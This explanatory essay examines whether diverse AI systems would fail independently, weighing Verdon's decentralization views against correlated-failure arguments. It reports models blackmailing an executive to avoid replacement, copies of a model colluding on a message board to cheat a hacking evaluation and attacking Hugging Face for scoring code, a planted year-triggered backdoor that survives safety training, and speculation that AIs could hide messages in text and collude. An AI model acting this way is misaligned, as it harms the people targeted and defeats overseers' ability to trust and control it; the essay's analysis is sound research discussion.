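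In its 2025 agentic misalignment tests, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Even if these five models, each from a different company, chose independently in that situation, all five would choose blackmail about 47% of the time, because the shared situation makes blackmail likely for each of them. The scenario was contrived and left the models few other options, and some of the 16 rarely used blackmail. Still, the results cast doubt on the hope that separate companies will automatically produce AIs with different vices.

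Copies of one model can lead one another to misbehave, which is worse than failing in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of separate copies of its models, mostly one research prototype, and each copy was supposed to work alone. According to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board and worked together on ways to cheat. Several hundred, over 90% of those active on the board at the time, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the code that would score them. Some wrote that they had ethical doubts, but this very rarely changed what they did. A calculation that assumed independent failures would have been badly wrong here, because the agents were drawing one another in. The incident is much weaker evidence about AIs from rival companies,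 which might not have joined.

Building AIs on several unrelated base models would give them some protection against picking up bad traits from one another. In 2025 a team that included Anthropic researchers reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They made one model express a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model began to express the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. Misaligned tendencies could also pass between models this way, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious numbers. But the effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models.

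## Replies to the objection, and what independence would not fix

If AIs fail together because developers build them alike, the natural reply is to build them differently. Verdon is trying to do this with hardware. At 0:45 in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he called the AI chip supply chain another point of failure. Nvidia dominates the chips, TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer, and ASML makes the lithography machines. He said anyone who attacks or takes over one of these companies more or less captures the field. He wants to "explode the variance" of ways to run AI, and his company Extropic is designing computers based on thermodynamics, which he expects to use far less energy. In 2026 he told Manifold that Extropic had made "very tangible progress", but he gave no figures. He also said somebody has to try such things whether or not they work, because nobody knows what is coming.

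That is a real hedge, but mostly against a blockade of Taiwan or a government that seizes control of chips. A flawed model keeps its flaw when it runs on a new kind of chip. New hardware would make AIs fail differently only if it led developers to use different kinds of models or different data. Verdon hopes for both. He thinks human-like intelligence is one point in a large space of possible intelligences. He also told Fridman (at 1:07) that denser computing would let AIs gather information and test hypotheses in the world, instead of all learning from the same internet. Separate experience would reduce the flaws that come from shared data. This may be his most useful idea for answering the objection, although he offered it as a remedy for centralization.

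Markets may not maintain this variety, however, because competition reduces it. In the earlier example of Fisher's theorem, the faster-growing type rises from half the population to 88% in a century. The variance in growth rates falls to 42% of its starting value over that century, and to 7% after two. To maintain variety, something has to keep supplying new types, as mutation does in biology. Verdon expects the industry to stay in a "local optimum" for a while, building more of the same chips.

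Open models let more people experiment, but they also lead to more copies of the same few systems. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether there will be one dominant AI or many, adds that AIs could pass learned material directly to one another, much as bacteria swap genes, and that this could make them more alike.

### What fine-tuning changes

Firms that start from the same base model can end up with different AIs, and Hubinger's early critic expected fine-tuning to make the difference. Suppose five firms adapt a base model that has a dangerous flaw, and each has a 50% chance of removing it. If their chances are independent, all five products keep the flaw only about 3% of the time. That is good protection in a redundant case but very poor protection in a weakest-link case, because at least one product keeps the flaw about 97% of the time.

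The 3% also depends on each firm having a reasonable chance of finding and removing the flaw. If each has only a 10% chance of removing it, the flaw remains in all five products 59% of the time. Shared safety tests would raise that figure further.

Some flaws do survive fine-tuning. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior persisted through standard safety training. The researchers planted this flaw, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such flaws arise by accident. Cohen and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Rishi Bommasani and others, which suggests that organizations are more likely to turn away the same people when they build on the same pretrained model.

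Fine-tuning probably helps most with faults that developers can see, such as rudeness or a willingness to answer dangerous questions. A hedge is most valuable against faults nobody has noticed, and we have much less reason to expect fine-tuning to remove those.

### Engineering independence

Developers could also deliberately design for independence. Cohen and colleagues studied how models come to misjudge the same person and looked for ways to prevent this when all the models must learn from one dataset.

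The simplest way to make the models' errors independent is to split the data and train each model on its own share. Each model then sees less data and so usually makes more errors. Even so, theory suggests that two models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than two copies of one model trained on all the data.

A second method keeps the dataset whole and varies the random choices made in training. It works if the training procedure is "replicable", which here means that with the same random choices it nearly always gives the same verdict on a person, whichever sample of data it learned from. Let q again be the chance that a single model misjudges the person, and let ρ be the chance that two samples lead to different verdicts. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

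P(all k models misjudge the person) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5% and ρ at 1%, five models all fail together at most 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000. But this guarantee holds for only 90% of datasets. On the other 10%, the models may still share a blind spot, and training more of them may not help. Reducing that 10% to 1% means cutting ρ to 0.01%, which would take several thousand times as much data. Cohen and colleagues therefore think splitting the data is better in most cases.

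Neither method can supply information missing from the data, such as the 1% group absent from the earlier sample. More data can fix that case, since a sample of 1,400 people would miss the group less than one time in a million. But even an enormous dataset may contain no examples of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

These results are about yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave systems that generate text to future work. Companies in Verdon's market would also have little commercial reason to differ from their rivals by training on less data. A company that trained on a fifth of the available data would probably have a worse product, while everyone would share the benefit of the difference.

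### One project or several

A single central AI has no variety, so correlated failure is not by itself a reason to prefer one. If harm requires every system to fail, even badly correlated AIs are safer than one. In the earlier example of ten AIs with a shared flaw, all ten failed together 2% of the time, while a single AI would fail 5% of the time.

People who favour centralization worry more about weakest-link cases. Some have proposed a Manhattan Project for AI. Forethought, a research group, examines the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* It tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse, because it would concentrate power, but finds the overall question very unclear.

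One critic replied by comparing AGI development to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are aligned AIs, others are misaligned, and each new project means more draws. If each draw has a 5% chance of being misaligned, six independent draws carry a 26% risk of at least one misaligned AI. The critic thought a bad draw would do more harm than a good draw could prevent, because people are easy to kill and threaten. The critic therefore favored drawing rarely, inspecting each ball, and using any aligned AIs to improve the contents of the urn before drawing again. More projects also give thieves more targets. In the critic's made-up numbers, a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing from one central project, but a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of three projects, even if the chance against each is only 33%.

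The urn argument is hard to combine with the correlated-failure objection. If AIs are all aligned or all misaligned together, as Hubinger expected, every draw brings up the same kind of ball and six draws are no riskier than one. Having several projects would then not add to the risk of misalignment, and the danger of monopoly would be a good reason to want them. Critics can make both objections only if the correlation is partial, which is quite possible. In the shared-flaw example, the chance that at least one of ten AIs fails is 28%, well below the figure for independent failures but far above the 5% for a single AI.

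Defenders of having several projects answered that one good project might help the rest avoid disaster, by finding a reliable way to align AI or by producing clear evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. The critic doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to their competitors. One defender conceded that having several projects could become the worse option once AIs can design world-ending weapons, and later guessed that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

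Several projects also allow more trial and error. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that developers have to get a single dominant AI right the first time. Researchers asked in 2015 to align GPT-4 without ever seeing it or its predecessors would almost certainly have failed. With many AIs of similar power, people can learn from a bad one and do better with the next. A careful central project could also learn from weaker models, as long as it gave none of them control, but in either case people would have to survive the early failures.

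### Would the sound AIs contain the others?

Even if different AIs failed independently, Verdon's argument would still require the sound ones to stop the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a mostly law-abiding society can keep in check. The comparison holds if enough AIs are aligned and if defence is about as easy as attack. If attack is much easier, one rogue AI could do immense damage however many good ones there are. According to the essay, defenders generally have the advantage in computer security, though perhaps not against a superintelligence, and the balance is hard to judge for biological weapons.

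The defenders also have to keep up. Vitalik Buterin, who shares Verdon's liking for decentralization, questioned whether they would in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, he said, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a large one. Suppose each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its current ability, and one starts 10% ahead of another. When the second has grown tenfold, the first is eleven times as capable as the second.

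Verdon expects ordinary exponential growth, and *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* leans weakly towards his view. A leader pulls away only if it can double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. If training each successor takes three to six months, a lead of a few months amounts to only one or two training cycles. But an AI that could improve itself without retraining might progress much faster, and the author stresses how uncertain this is.

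Even if containment works at first, competition could weaken it. An AI that spends some of its resources on people has less left for its own growth. If misaligned AIs start as 1% of the population and double each period, while aligned ones multiply by 1.9, the misaligned ones reach half the population after about 90 periods. People would have most of a century to respond if a period is a year, but less than eight years if it is a month. Verdon would say that customers steer this evolution by choosing which AIs to run. That works only as long as customers control the resources AIs need to grow.

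AIs with different aims might also join forces. Some AI safety writers doubt that misaligned AIs would be hostile enough to one another for people to play them off against each other. They suggest that very capable AIs might cooperate by predicting one another's decisions, inspecting one another's code, or hiding messages in ordinary text. The AIs might even build a joint successor that serves a weighted mixture of their aims.

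A simpler version of the argument needs none of this. Imagine a tribe that tries to play two rival colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they share a diplomatic culture and meet constantly, while the tribe talks to each only occasionally. Whenever the tribe makes an offer, the powers have many chances to discuss it and find a bargain that suits them better. They can end up dividing the tribe's land without trusting each other. Humans might be in the tribe's position if AIs can negotiate with one another far faster than with us.

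One response is that misaligned AIs would have conflicting goals, while partly aligned AIs would naturally form a coalition around the human interests they share. The story of the tribe also assumes that neither power cares about the tribe. A capable AI that cared about people could follow the negotiations and speak up for human interests. So the tribe argument is strongest if every AI is misaligned, and it weakens if some powerful ones are not. AIs with many different aims provide that protection only if some of those aims are good for us.

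### Keeping variety without the worst outcomes

In the 2026 Manifold interview, Steve Hsu told Verdon that the safety camp would compromise by accepting as much variance as they could get, provided that the risk of its going very badly for humans was as low as possible. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He argued that disruptive innovations come from rare, extreme events, and that suppressing variance suppresses those events too. He also argued that it makes society rigid, so that it breaks when conditions change.

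Verdon is sometimes right that preventing bad extremes also prevents good ones. An AI that can design new medicines may also be able to design new poisons, and a rule that prevents one may prevent the other. But good and bad extremes don't always come from the same source. Verdon's own proposal to make people liable for the AIs they deploy is meant to discourage harmful products while leaving useful ones alone, which is a version of what he calls impossible.

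His favourite examples also have limited losses. He praised San Francisco's start-up accelerators for encouraging variance that produces huge returns. An investor in a hundred start-ups can lose only the money invested, and one great success can pay for all the failures. But if one of the hundred could kill everyone, no return on the other 99 would make up for it. Liability also fails in this case, because nobody would be left to sue.

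Verdon's answer about permanent losses is that stopping technological development can cause them too. He described a tightly controlled world that does this and is eventually wiped out by an asteroid that a more advanced civilization could have deflected. This is a reasonable argument against stopping forever, but a weak one against a delay of a few decades, because impacts that large are probably at least hundreds of thousands of years apart.

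Verdon is more persuasive about what it would take to remove the danger completely. He and Hsu agreed that somebody would need power over the whole planet, because any country left out could keep building. Verdon said the controllers would have to police all computing power and everyone tinkering in a basement. He expects such a system to attract people who want power for themselves, so in his view preventing one catastrophe would make another more likely.

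In 2024, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at around 8% or 9%. He argued that AI might be less like the printing press than like the rare cases in which a more capable species replaced a weaker one. But he also warned that putting all the power into one organization could create an inescapable Big Brother. His d/acc programme tries to avoid both dangers by choosing which technologies to speed up and favouring those that help people defend themselves. If that made defence easier relative to attack, it would make some of the worst outcomes less likely without central control.

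Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026, and a16z crypto summed up the core question as whether acceleration can be steered or is beyond our control. Buterin's programme depends on steering it. Verdon told Manifold that nobody can stop progress from taking every possible path, though he thinks people can avoid causing needless suffering.
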